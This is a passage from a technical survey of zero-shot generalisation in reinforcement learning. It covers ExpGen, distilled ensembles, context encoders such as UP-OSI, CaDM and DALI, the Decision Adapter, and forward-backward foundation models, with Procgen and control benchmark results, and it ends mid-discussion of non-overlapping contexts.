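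In Maze, the exploration policy needed its recurrent layer at every training-set size, but adding one to a reward-seeking PPO agent gave no clear improvement at test time. The agent's training score rose from 9.1 to 9.5, while its test score went from 5.6 to 5.4, a change within the noise. Remembering which corridors it has visited helps an agent in any maze, whereas remembering which training maze it is in helps only during training. Whether the warning from the hidden walls applies therefore depends on what training rewards the agent for remembering.

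### When exploration takes over

At test time, ExpGen works as follows:

1. Each of ten memoryless, reward-seeking policies samples an action for the current frame.
2. If at least k of them choose the same action, the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, the agent draws a random number n from a geometric distribution and follows the exploration policy for n steps, which is two steps on average.
4. The agent then consults the ensemble again.

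The random number of steps prevents loops. If exploration always lasted one step, the agent could explore by moving left, reach a cell where the ensemble agrees on going right, and repeat this until time ran out.

ExpGen trains all ten policies on the same 200 levels instead of splitting the levels among them. It uses an ordinary loss with no disagreement penalty, so the policies differ only through chance in their starting weights and experience. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem, because all ten may have learned the same wrong response. In that case, the agent follows that response and never explores.

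The researchers tested in Maze whether the type of exploration matters. Each solved maze is worth 10 points.

| Method | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| Ensemble with random actions on disagreement | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

The ensemble with random actions improves on PPO by 0.6 points, and replacing the random actions with the exploration policy adds another 2.0. Zisselman and colleagues also trained a single policy on a weighted sum of the exploration reward and the game's reward. At its best setting, this policy beat PPO but not ExpGen, so keeping the two goals in separate policies helps.

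The main drawback is the amount of training. If each of the eleven policies trains for the standard 25 million steps, the total is 275 million. Training a single agent for longer does not give the same benefit, at least for IDAAC. Its test performance in Maze and Jumper peaked at around 25 million steps in a run of 100 million. A smaller ensemble performs almost as well, with four policies scoring 8.0 in Maze compared with 8.2 for ten.

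Exploring is also risky where one wrong action can be disastrous. The exploration policy learns to avoid anything that ends an episode, but it may not recognise a new hazard. Zisselman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding an ensemble that estimates each action's advantage so that the agent can reject actions that look harmful.

### Comparing the routes on sixteen games

Zisselman and colleagues compared ExpGen with earlier methods on all of Procgen, using 200 training levels and 25 million steps. They took most of the other methods' scores from the original papers but ran LEEP and IDAAC themselves with the original code. The table gives average test scores over ten runs. ExpGen can train its reward-seeking policies with any algorithm, so the table lists it once with PPO and once with IDAAC, which trains its features to hide the order of frames. The last row is the average across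 games after each game's score is rescaled using Procgen's published minimum and maximum.

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| FruitBot | 26.2 | 27.9 | 16.4 | 26.2 | 28.4 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| Ninja | 6.1 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
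| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| CaveFlyer | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Chaser | 3.1 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Climber | 5.4 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
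| Miner | 7.8 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Rescaled average | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

IDAAC scores far higher than ExpGen with PPO in BigFish and Plunder. Colours vary between levels in these games, but the right response to what is on the screen stays much the same, which suits a method that filters out irrelevant features. ExpGen with PPO scores higher in Maze and Heist, where the right route is different in every level and a wrong turn mostly wastes time. In Heist, IDAAC scores 3.5, close to the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play, while ExpGen completes about 74% of new levels.

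The threshold k indicates how much of ExpGen's performance comes from exploration. It is set separately for each game, and in StarPilot, FruitBot, BossFight, CoinRun and Leaper it is 1. A single policy is enough to meet that threshold, so the exploration policy never acts in those games. In another seven games k is 2. With 15 possible actions, at least two of ten policies would choose the same action 98% of the time even if they all chose uniformly at random, so exploration should be very rare there too. Only Maze, Heist, Jumper and BigFish have thresholds of 4 or more. Gains in the other games must come mainly from using several policies or from differences in implementation. Someone applying ExpGen to a new game would also have to find a suitable threshold.

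LEEP scores below PPO in 13 of the 16 games, much worse than its original results on four games suggested. In Miner it scores 1.1, about the same as random play. But it also scored only 1.9 on Miner's training levels, compared with 11.3 for PPO, so it had failed to learn the game at all. Training for 50 million steps did not help. Ghosh and colleagues had tuned LEEP's penalty on Maze, where the rerun closely matches their result, and the same settings may not suit other kinds of game.

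Combining ExpGen with IDAAC gives the best average, and about four fifths of the improvement over IDAAC alone comes from Maze and Heist. The combination keeps IDAAC's high scores in BigFish and Plunder, so the two routes complement each other. In Maze it does slightly worse than ExpGen with PPO, probably because IDAAC scores 6.4 on the training mazes, compared with 9.1 for PPO. PPG, which trains the policy and the value estimate in separate phases, beats the combination in StarPilot with a score of 47.2. No method exceeds 4.2 in Dodgeball.

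Newer Procgen results are hard to add to this table. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 500 hard-mode levels of eight games and 50 million steps, while the hard setting that *Impoola* (2025) describes has 1,000 levels and 100 million steps. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* does use 200 easy levels, but its own version of PPG scores about 10% higher on unseen levels than the original. Keshari examined the code of eleven projects that test on unseen levels and found that six report a running average taken while the policy is still changing. Small differences between scores from separate papers therefore mean little, but ExpGen's gains in Maze and Heist are much larger than such differences.

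### Learning from people who have to explore

A later experiment, which used imitation instead of rewards, supports the idea that exploratory behaviour transfers well. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) asked people to play 200 levels each of Maze and Heist and trained recurrent networks to copy them. Some players saw the whole level, while "blindfolded" players saw only the area around their character and so had to search for the goal. The networks received the full image whichever kind of player they copied.

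Both networks did about equally well on the training levels. On new levels, the one that copied blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the other got slightly worse. Blindfolded players took longer routes through the mazes, an average of 51.6 steps rather than 28.6, so they produced more data. To test whether the extra data caused the difference, the researchers gave the other network more demonstrations until the total number of steps matched, and it still overfitted.

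They also prove a bound on the error in which one term grows with √(I/m), where I is the amount of information the demonstrator uses about the particular task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks, provided the demonstrator can still solve the tasks.

The same method helped a real robot arm insert pegs into matching holes. After training on only a square and a star, a robot that copied ordinary demonstrations inserted a plus-shaped peg 20% of the time and an ellipse 17% of the time. When a mask had hidden the shape of the hole from the demonstrators, the rates were 100% and 96%. But hiding too much does harm. Under heavy image noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot did much worse than with the mask.

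### Averaging copies of one trained agent

The distilled ensembles of Weltevrede and colleagues take much less compute to build, because every member is trained to copy a single trained agent, the teacher. The copies differ only in their starting weights, so averaging them cannot remove a mistake they all learned from the teacher.

Their theory explains when the average should generalise. It concerns tasks with a symmetry group G, a set of transformations that leave the right action unchanged. In their robot-arm task, for example, rotating the whole arm around the goal does not change how the joints should turn. The training contexts contain only a smaller group B of these rotations, such as the four quarter turns. The theory measures how well B covers G by

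κ = max over g in G of [ min over b in B of ‖ψ(g) − ψ(b)‖ ],

where ψ(g) is the matrix that carries out transformation g, and the norm is the furthest apart that two matrices can send the same vector of length 1. With four evenly spaced training positions, no test position is more than 45° from the nearest one, and κ = 2 sin(22.5°) ≈ 0.77. With two positions κ is 1.41, and with eight it is 0.39.

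The proof first shows that the average of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks breaks the symmetry by an amount at most proportional to κ. Second, it shows that the average of N copies differs from this infinite average by an amount proportional to 1/√N, with high probability. Third, it shows that a small error in the actions causes only a small loss of return if the environment and policies are smooth enough. Combining these steps gives the earlier bound on the lost return, with one term for κ and one for the number of copies.

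The smoothness condition is very strict. It requires γ · L_T · (1 + L_π) < 1, where L_T limits how much a difference between two states can grow in one step and L_π limits how strongly the policy reacts to such a difference. If differences can persist from step to step (L_T = 1) and γ = 0.99, then L_π must be below about 0.01, so the policy could barely respond to its surroundings. The theorem is therefore more useful for its two suggestions, to average more copies and to train them on more varied states.

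More varied states can also come from the same contexts. In a harder version of the robot-arm task, the arm's starting pose varied too. A single copy trained on the teacher's runs in four contexts had a test return of 0.39. Adding runs in the same contexts from other poses, chosen to complete the symmetry, raised the return to 0.48. Choosing the extra poses at random gave 0.49, so the variety seems to matter more than the symmetry.

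*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) uses a cross-shaped grid to illustrate why variety in training helps. The goal is in the centre, and each of four training contexts has its own background colour and starts the agent in a different arm of the cross. On the shortest paths, the colour perfectly predicts the right move, so the agent can learn to choose its moves by colour. If the agent first wanders into the other arms, it sees every colour with every move, so the colour no longer predicts the right one.

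Explore-Go begins each training episode with a random number of exploration steps and trains the main agent only on what happens afterwards. On Procgen, it made no clear difference in 11 games. It may have helped in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and slightly hurt performance in Chaser and Ninja. The researchers suspect that their exploration agent did not reach varied enough states.

Extra states can also do harm if the agent learns the wrong values for them. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) added random moves to the training data of a DQN agent in the four-room grid. Its test performance improved slightly, but its value estimates became less accurate. Explore-Go improved test performance further while keeping the value estimates accurate.

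The distillation experiments in the same grid used an agent trained with PPO and Explore-Go as the teacher. Copies trained on more varied states did better on unseen layouts than copies trained only on the teacher's usual paths, and ten copies beat one on every dataset. On one dataset, a single copy scored 0.72 and the average of ten scored 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the teacher. When half of the data came from an exploration policy, copying the recorded actions worked badly because the copies also learned to explore aimlessly. Copying the probabilities that the teacher would give to each action in those states avoided this problem.

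The best ensemble needed about 12% more environment steps than training the teacher alone. Each copy took around ten minutes to train and the teacher about two hours, so ten copies nearly double the computing time if they train one after another. This approach needs far fewer environment steps than ExpGen, but Weltevrede and colleagues did not test distilled ensembles on Procgen, so the two methods' benefits are hard to compare. Their method averages the copies and does not use disagreement to decide when to explore. Using these copies in ExpGen's switching rule would avoid most of the training ExpGen needs, but they might agree too often because they all imitate the same teacher.

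## Inferring the context and conditioning the policy on it

An adaptive policy can respond to a change in gravity because its actions also depend on ĉ, its estimate of the context, whereas ExpGen's reward-seeking policies cannot detect such a change. Building an adaptive policy requires deciding how to train the encoder that produces ĉ from recent experience and how to feed ĉ into the policy network. These decisions are largely separate.

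### Regression onto known parameters

The designer of a simulator knows the gravity in every training episode, so the simplest way to train an encoder is to have it predict that number and correct its errors. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, did this for simulated robots. Their system, UP-OSI, has two networks. The universal policy (UP) receives the state and the physical parameters μ, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, and outputs an action. The online system identification network (OSI) receives the current state and the last three time steps of motion, and outputs an estimate of μ. Training works as follows:

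1. Train the universal policy across randomly drawn values of μ, giving it the true value each time.
2. Run this policy with the true values and record short stretches of motion, each labelled with the μ that produced it.
3. Train OSI to minimise the squared error between its estimate and μ.
4. Run the policy with OSI's estimates in place of the true values, add the new recordings to the old ones, and retrain OSI.
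5. Repeat step 4 until performance stops improving, which took three to five rounds.

Without the fourth step, the system performed much worse than the universal policy with the true parameters. Suppose the true friction is 0.5 and OSI's first estimate is 0.8. The policy then moves as if the ground had more grip than it does, and slips in a way that never occurred in the first recordings, where the policy was always given the true friction. OSI's next estimate is based on this unfamiliar motion, so its error can grow. The later recordings pair such slips with the correct friction. After retraining, the system performed nearly as well as the universal policy with the true parameters.

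Yu and colleagues had first tried an ensemble, training separate policies for different parameter values and fitting one network to all of them. The network often generalised poorly, because a small change in a parameter sometimes required a drastically different way of moving.

UP-OSI also coped with changes during an episode. A one-legged robot hopped along a track with a friction of 0.9, except for one stretch where the friction was different. UP-OSI did about as well as the universal policy given the true friction at every moment, and sometimes better. The universal policy did worse when its friction input was fixed at 0.9.

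More surprisingly, in a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, the policy did significantly better with OSI's estimates than with the true parameters. It was trained on poles of up to 0.8 m and tested on poles of up to 1.4 m with heavier weights attached. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changing estimates may have switched the policy between behaviours it had already learned. Another possible reason is that the policy had never received the true values as inputs, whereas OSI had learned to output values from the training range.

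This approach needs a simulator with a parameter for everything that can vary. OSI estimated at most four quantities at a time, and Yu and colleagues call identifying many parameters at once an unsolved problem. They tested the system only in simulation.

### Learning the context by predicting motion

An encoder can also learn to infer gravity without receiving its value. Suppose an object falls from rest for 0.1 seconds under a gravity of either 5 or 15 m/s². Its speed is then 0.5 or 1.5 m/s. If both cases are equally common, a predictor that cannot distinguish them minimises its expected squared error by predicting 1.0 m/s, which gives an error of 0.25 every time. If an encoder processes data from an earlier fall and passes the predictor information about gravity, the error can drop to zero. Training on prediction error therefore pushes the encoder to represent gravity, or something equivalent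 to it.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built their method, CaDM, on this idea. Its encoder reads the last K actions and changes in state, and outputs a vector ĉₜ. Two further networks use the vector. The forward model f predicts the next state, and the backward model b works out the previous one. All three networks train together to minimise

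L = −(1/M) · Σᵢ [log f(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, ĉₜ) + β · log b(sᵢ | sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ, ĉₜ)],

where the sum runs over the next M steps and β is a weight. A single ĉₜ has to serve for all M steps, which favours lasting properties such as mass over passing ones such as the current speed. The backward model is there to keep the encoder from fitting the forward transitions of the training environments too closely. In an experiment on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the full loss worked better than versions without the backward model or the later steps.

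CaDM chooses actions by planning. It predicts the results of many candidate action sequences, refines the best ones, takes the first action and plans again. Planning this way requires a known reward function. The table compares PE-TS, an existing planner that uses an ensemble of dynamics models, with and without CaDM. Both test sets used masses or other physical parameters outside the training range, with values further outside it in the extreme set. The scores are average returns over five runs.

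| Robot | Method | Training | Moderate test | Extreme test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PE-TS | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 |
| HalfCheetah | PE-TS with CaDM | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 |
| Ant | PE-TS | 1,183 | 1,075 | 857 |
| Ant | PE-TS with CaDM | 2,848 | 2,121 | 1,201 |
| SlimHumanoid | PE-TS | 1,340 | 759 | 810 |
| SlimHumanoid | PE-TS with CaDM | 1,372 | 904 | 815 |

On HalfCheetah, the return of PE-TS fell by more than half from training to the moderate test, while the return of the version with CaDM fell by 14%. The differences on SlimHumanoid are well within the spread between runs.

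The separate encoder matters because access to the history alone did not produce these gains. When Lee and colleagues fed past transitions straight into a simple dynamics model, its return in the moderate HalfCheetah test fell from 1,027 to 761. With CaDM's encoder, the same simple model reached 1,556.

The learned vector can also be an extra input to an ordinary policy. Adding it raised a PPO agent's return from −1,113 to −280 in the moderate test on a pendulum with unfamiliar masses and lengths. On HalfCheetah the return rose from 808 to 1,224, but the runs varied so much that the ranges overlap. Adding the vector made no difference on CartPole, where plain PPO already scored 199 out of 200.

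Later work extended the approach to images. *Prototypical context-aware dynamics generalization for high-dimensional model-based reinforcement learning* (2022) builds its estimate of the context from a set of learned prototypes, and trains the encoder to match different parts of a trajectory to the same prototypes. Biedenkapp describes a 2024 method whose encoder learns to represent only the factors that matter in the states the current policy visits.

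### DALI: a context encoder inside a world model

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on episodes that the model generates. The model's recurrent state can pick up hidden gravity by itself, but the same limited memory also has to track how everything is moving. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, therefore add a separate transformer encoder. Their method, DALI, trains it on a recent window of observations o and actions a to minimise

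‖oₜ₊₁ − f(oₜ, aₜ, ĉₜ)‖²,

where f is a small prediction network. An optional second loss asks for a linear map from ĉₜ to the world model's reading of the current observation, and another map back. In the shallow version of DALI, only the part of the world model that interprets observations receives ĉₜ. In the deep version, the recurrent state, the reward predictor, the policy and the value estimate receive it too. The shallow version performed well consistently, and the reported results all use it.

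According to a theorem by Röder and colleagues, a short window is enough to identify the context if observations far apart in time are nearly independent and the agent explores enough to make contexts look different. They note that the theorem does not cover how well the policy then performs. They also say that DALI's recurrent state retains more information about the context than DreamerV3's, but the inequality they give for this guarantees only that any shortfall is small.

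The DALI experiments used two simulated tasks, swinging a ball into a cup and walking. Training gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s², and the hardest tests went as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6. The length of the ball's string and the strength of the walker's joints also varied. The table gives scores outside the training range, on a scale where 1 is roughly the maximum. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, with ten runs per method. The agents with the true context used the same world model and received the actual physical values, through either the shallow or the deep route.

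| Task and input | DreamerV3 without context | True context, shallow | True context, deep | DALI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, measurements | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Ball in cup, images | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Walker, measurements | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The paper's largest reported gain, 96.4% over DreamerV3, is the rise from 0.14 to 0.27 in the second row. A score of 0.27 is still poor, since every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on this task inside the training range. For each task, the DALI column shows the better of two versions, with and without the optional loss. This loss helped with the ball and mostly hurt with the walker, so a new task would require trying both versions. With the walker and image input, the agent with the true context and shallow route did best, scoring 0.777 against DALI's 0.758.

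DALI outperformed the agents given the true context in all three rows, much as OSI's estimates outperformed the true parameters on long poles. Röder and colleagues suggest that the agents given the true values overfit to the training contexts. These agents also never received a gravity value of 19.6 in training, whereas an encoder that infers context from motion may produce a vector closer to those the policy has already seen.

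To see what the encoder had learned, the researchers changed one of the eight numbers in ĉ and had the world model predict a swinging ball. The ball swung faster, as it would under stronger gravity, and also as if its string were shorter. One number might mix the two because the period of a small swing depends on string length divided by gravity, so halving the length has the same effect on the period as doubling gravity. Training on motion does little to make an encoder separate properties that change the motion in similar ways.

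### Keeping a belief over contexts

Unlike a single estimate, a belief shows how uncertain the context is, because it gives every possible context a probability based on the history so far. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies each context's probability by how likely the observed outcome was under that context, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose weak and strong gravity are equally likely, and a long jump happens 60% of the time under weak gravity and 20% under strong. After one long jump, the probability of weak gravity is 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%. After a second long jump, it is 90%. An agent that tracks this uncertainty can make a test jump on safe ground before it attempts a dangerous gap.

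A Bayes-optimal policy makes the best possible trade-off between learning about the context and earning reward, but computing one exactly is practical only in very small problems. *VariBAD* (2019) learns an approximation. A recurrent network reads the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs the mean and variance of a learned task variable. The policy receives both along with the state. The network learns by predicting transitions and rewards.

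In a small grid world with a hidden goal, VariBAD came close to the Bayes-optimal policy, and by the third episode it matched an agent that knew where the goal was. Zero-shot generalisation allows only the first episode, in which even a Bayes-optimal agent has to search. VariBAD also assumes access to a distribution of training tasks and tailors its policies to it. If those tasks are few or unrepresentative, its belief about a new task can be wrong but have little uncertainty.

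### Training the memory and the policy together

A single network can also serve as both encoder and policy. RL² (2016) trains a recurrent network to map the history directly to actions, using only the return as its training signal. The network's hidden state takes the place of ĉ. AMAGO uses a transformer for the same purpose. Such a policy can learn to make a test jump if doing so raises the return, without anyone specifying what the context is.

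The return is a weak signal for learning what to remember. Yu and colleagues conjectured that splitting the problem would speed up learning, because supervised learning could then train one of the two parts. In the maze with hidden walls, a recurrent policy trained end to end learned to recognise its training mazes but gained nothing in new ones. Lee and colleagues tested a simple related method, a PPO policy that received the last 5 to 15 transitions as extra input. In the moderate tests, the extra input raised the pendulum return from −1,113 to −476 but lowered the HalfCheetah return from 808 to 361. CaDM's vector led to higher returns in both.

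*A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of prompt for decision transformers, which learn by imitation to predict the next action in a recorded sequence. Some received a demonstration of the new task, while others received only its parameters, such as a target position or speed. The parameters alone worked as well or better, which suggests that the demonstrations helped mainly by identifying the task.

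The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Input | Training signal | Output | Context labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP-OSI | Last few states and actions | Error in the known parameters | Physical parameters | Needed |
| CaDM | Recent actions and changes in state | Prediction of later and earlier states | A learned vector | Not needed |
| DALI | Recent observations and actions | Prediction of the next observation | A learned vector | Not needed |
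| VariBAD | History, including rewards | Prediction of transitions and rewards | A mean and a variance | Not needed |
| RL² and AMAGO | History, including rewards | Return | An action | Not needed |

CaDM and DALI need no labels, but their losses train the encoder to capture only information that helps predict motion. If the context determines whether the coin is on the left or the right and nothing on the screen shows which, every movement looks the same in both cases. These losses would then not train the encoder to represent the difference, whereas a method that also predicts rewards or learns from the return would.

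### Concatenation and generated weights

The context estimate ĉ is usually concatenated with the state and fed to the policy, whose first layer then computes W₁s + W₂ĉ + b. The context shifts this result by the same amount for every state, and the state weights W₁ are the same in every context, so any interaction between state and context must come from later layers.

Suppose a vehicle's steering works normally when c = 1 and in reverse when c = −1, and s is its distance to the right of its lane. A good steering command is −c · s. A network that receives s and c together as inputs has to approximate this product with its hidden units. A hypernetwork, a second network that outputs weights for the first, only has to output the weight −c, which the first network then multiplies by s.

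Concatenation can also make training more delicate. Biedenkapp notes that it suits some learning algorithms better than others, and may require very different settings.

### The Decision Adapter

Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, designed a policy that lets a hypernetwork generate a small part of its weights. This part, the adapter, is a small network inserted between two layers of the ordinary policy network. To choose an action in state s with context c, the Decision Adapter works as follows:

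1. Pass s through the first layers to obtain features x.
2. Feed c to the hypernetwork H, which outputs the adapter's weights θ = H(c).
3. Run the adapter with these weights to obtain x′ = A(x | θ).
4. Add the result to the original features, giving x + x′.
5. Pass the sum through the remaining layers to obtain the action.

The adapter reduces 256 features to 32 and expands them back to 256, which takes 2 × 256 × 32 = 16,384 weights instead of the 65,536 in a full layer. Generating the weights in chunks keeps the hypernetwork small. The value network also has an adapter, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm, SAC, is unchanged.

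An earlier design, cGate, multiplies each state feature by a number computed from the context. The Decision Adapter can do the same, and can also mix features and apply nonlinear functions to them.

#### When a context-unaware policy must fail

Beukman and colleagues first show why a policy may need the context at all. An agent stands at the centre of N widely spaced goals, all equally far away. The context determines which goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that knows the context goes straight there. A deterministic context-unaware policy has to visit the goals one after another, so its discounted return, as a share of the best possible, is at most

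(1/N) · (1 − γᴺᵈ) / (1 − γᵈ),

where d is the smallest number of steps between two goals. With four goals, d = 20 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 28%. As the goals move further apart, it falls towards 1/N, here 25%. If the goal regions all overlap, one policy can head for the shared area in every context and lose only the few extra steps this takes.

In this example the context changes the reward. To connect it to dynamics, the paper describes a version in which the goal is fixed and the context rotates the direction of every movement, and it shows that a change of coordinates turns one problem into the other. But this change depends on the context, which an unaware agent doesn't know, so the limit does not automatically carry over. When the goal is hidden, even an agent with perfect memory learns nothing until it reaches a goal, whereas when movements are rotated, the first step reveals the rotation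 and an adaptive policy can head for the goal from then on.

Experiments with a simple control problem showed both cases. The agent has to keep a number x close to 0, and its action a changes x in proportion to c · a. When c was always positive, the unaware policy did only slightly worse than one with concatenation. When c could be positive or negative, the same action moved x in opposite directions and the unaware policy failed completely.

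#### Results with relevant and irrelevant context

All the agents except the unaware one received the true context. In the control problem, they trained on c = −5, −1, 1 and 5 and were tested on 201 values between −10 and 10. The Decision Adapter averaged around 190 out of 200 and did better than concatenation, cGate and FLAP, which generates only the policy's final layer. In a harder version with two context variables, it averaged around 160. Its advantage over concatenation was greatest far from the training values, where it scored 50 to 150 points more.

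In CartPole with varying pole lengths, by contrast, the unaware policy eventually generalised about as well as the others. However, it needed more than 600,000 steps to reach an average of 400 out of 500, while Concatenation, cGate and the Decision Adapter needed fewer than 100,000.

In practice, a designer may not know which variables matter and may include some that don't. To imitate this, the researchers added inputs that had no effect on the environment and set them to 1 throughout training and 0 in the test. With no such inputs, the three context-aware designs did equally well on CartPole. As more were added, concatenation and cGate got sharply worse, while the Decision Adapter stayed fairly stable. With 100 irrelevant inputs, it still did much better than concatenation did with 20. The simulated Ant robot and the simple control problem showed the same pattern.

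An input that is always 1 in training acts as a constant that the network can learn to rely on. If 20 such inputs each have a weight of 0.1, they add 2 to a unit's input in training and nothing in the test. However, the hypernetwork receives the same inputs, so this doesn't explain why the Decision Adapter is less sensitive to them.

The failures came mostly from the irrelevant inputs changing between training and test. The number of these inputs made little difference for any design when they varied randomly around 1 in both training and test. But when they varied around 0 in both, 100 of them still hurt concatenation and cGate on CartPole, and some runs of the Decision Adapter also did badly.

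The scale of the context also matters. In another CartPole test, the pole's mass could be far larger than in training. Dividing the mass by its training value made the test inputs very large. Concatenation then failed to generalise at all, and the Decision Adapter did worse than the unaware policy. Dividing by a larger number, with the same training data, greatly improved both. This supports the idea that true context values can hurt performance outside the training range because the network has never received such inputs.

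The Decision Adapter takes longer to train than the other designs and can overfit if the training contexts are too similar. Its performance also falls when the context is noisy, which matters because an encoder's estimate always contains some error. A 2026 paper on dynamics-aligned shared hypernetworks combines inference and conditioning by generating weights from the inferred context. It tests this method on the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, in which a context can reverse the effect of an action.

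### Behavioural foundation models under mixed dynamics

So far the agent has had one task and the environment has varied. A behavioural foundation model is an agent that learns from recorded behaviour without any rewards and receives its task only afterwards, as a reward function. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, studied a common type called forward-backward (FB) representations. An FB model learns how often the agent can expect to visit each future state s⁺ after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. It approximates this as a product of two networks,

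F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺),

where the vector z selects one of many policies. To perform a new task, the agent averages B(s) weighted by the reward of each state, uses the result as z, and takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

If the recordings come from environments with different dynamics and the model can't distinguish them, it averages their futures. Suppose an agent stands between two doors. In half of the recorded layouts only the left door is open, and in the other half only the right. In every layout, going through the open door is worth 0.9, walking into the closed one 0, and taking a slow detour 0.5. The average value of each door is 0.45, so the agent always takes the detour, even though the open door would be better in every layout. In the experiments, the value estimates of a standard FB model did not reflect the walls, and the agent tried to walk through them.

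The remedy, Belief-FB, is again a context encoder. A transformer reads a set of transitions, ignoring their order, and outputs a vector h. It learns by predicting next states, without context labels. F receives h together with z. Giving h to B as well made the results worse.

Rotation-FB also changes how training chooses z. The standard method draws z from all directions equally, so policies for different layouts still interfere with one another in the same region. Rotation-FB draws z from directions close to h, which gives each kind of dynamics its own region. The paper proves that the error then depends on the largest region, not the total number of environments. But the proof assumes that each region has its own parameters, whereas the actual networks share parameters across regions.

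The table gives average scores in seen and unseen environments. The first two tasks are mazes with changing walls, and in the third a simulated ant walks in wind from different directions. HILP, another reward-free method, learns features whose distances reflect the number of steps between states. The last row is for an FB model that receives a label for each environment.

| Method | Four rooms, seen | Four rooms, unseen | Point mass, seen | Point mass, unseen | Ant, seen | Ant, unseen |
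|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| HILP | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 410 | 410 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |
| FB with environment label | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |

The label gives the best scores in seen environments and the worst in unseen ones. It separates the training environments perfectly but doesn't show how a new one resembles them. Rahme's level-identifying encoder had the same weakness on Procgen. In the ant task, by contrast, the learned vectors lay on a circle where position matched the wind's direction, including for the four unseen directions.

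Before each test, a random policy explores the new environment and the encoder receives the resulting trajectory, which is more help than zero-shot generalisation usually allows. In the four-room maze, 50 steps of exploration gave poor results, and performance levelled off at around 100 steps, the length of an episode. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that random exploration may not be enough in more complex environments. If the trajectory never comes near a door, it contains no evidence of whether the door is open.

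## When one policy can serve every context

An adaptive policy needs an encoder, recent experience as its input, and a network that can use the encoder's output. Adaptation is not worth adding if a single context-unaware policy already does well in every context. Whether such a policy exists depends on how much the right actions differ between contexts and how much the wrong ones reduce the return.

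### Overlapping and non-overlapping contexts

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overlapping from non-overlapping families of contexts. A family is overlapping if one context-unaware policy can come close to the best possible return in every context. It is non-overlapping if every such policy falls short of that return by at least a fixed amount in some context.

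The formal definition first rescales returns, so that 0 and 1 stand for a fixed low and a fixed high return on the task. Write J̄ᶜ(π) for the rescaled return of policy π in context c, and π*ᶜ for the best policy in that context. The contexts are non-overlapping if there is a number ε > 0 such that every context-unaware policy π satisfies

max over c of [ J̄ᶜ(π*ᶜ) − J̄ᶜ(π) ] ≥ ε.

Benjamins and colleagues had already proved a related result that does not account for the size of the loss. For any two contexts, either one policy is optimal in both, or the contexts require different actions in some state. But such a conflict does not by itself make adaptation worthwhile, because the wrong action may barely reduce the return. Benad and colleagues' definition measures this loss, though it sets no minimum for ε.

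### An actuator that may be reversed

The clearest non-overlapping case is a control that sometimes works backwards, like a borrowed laptop whose trackpad scrolls the opposite way. Suppose an agent wants to keep a number x at 0, and its action a changes x according to

x′ = x + c · a,

where c is +1 or −1 with equal probability and stays fixed for the episode. The agent starts at x = 1, and each step costs the square of the new position, x′². An agent that knows c chooses a = −c, reaches 0 at once and pays nothing.

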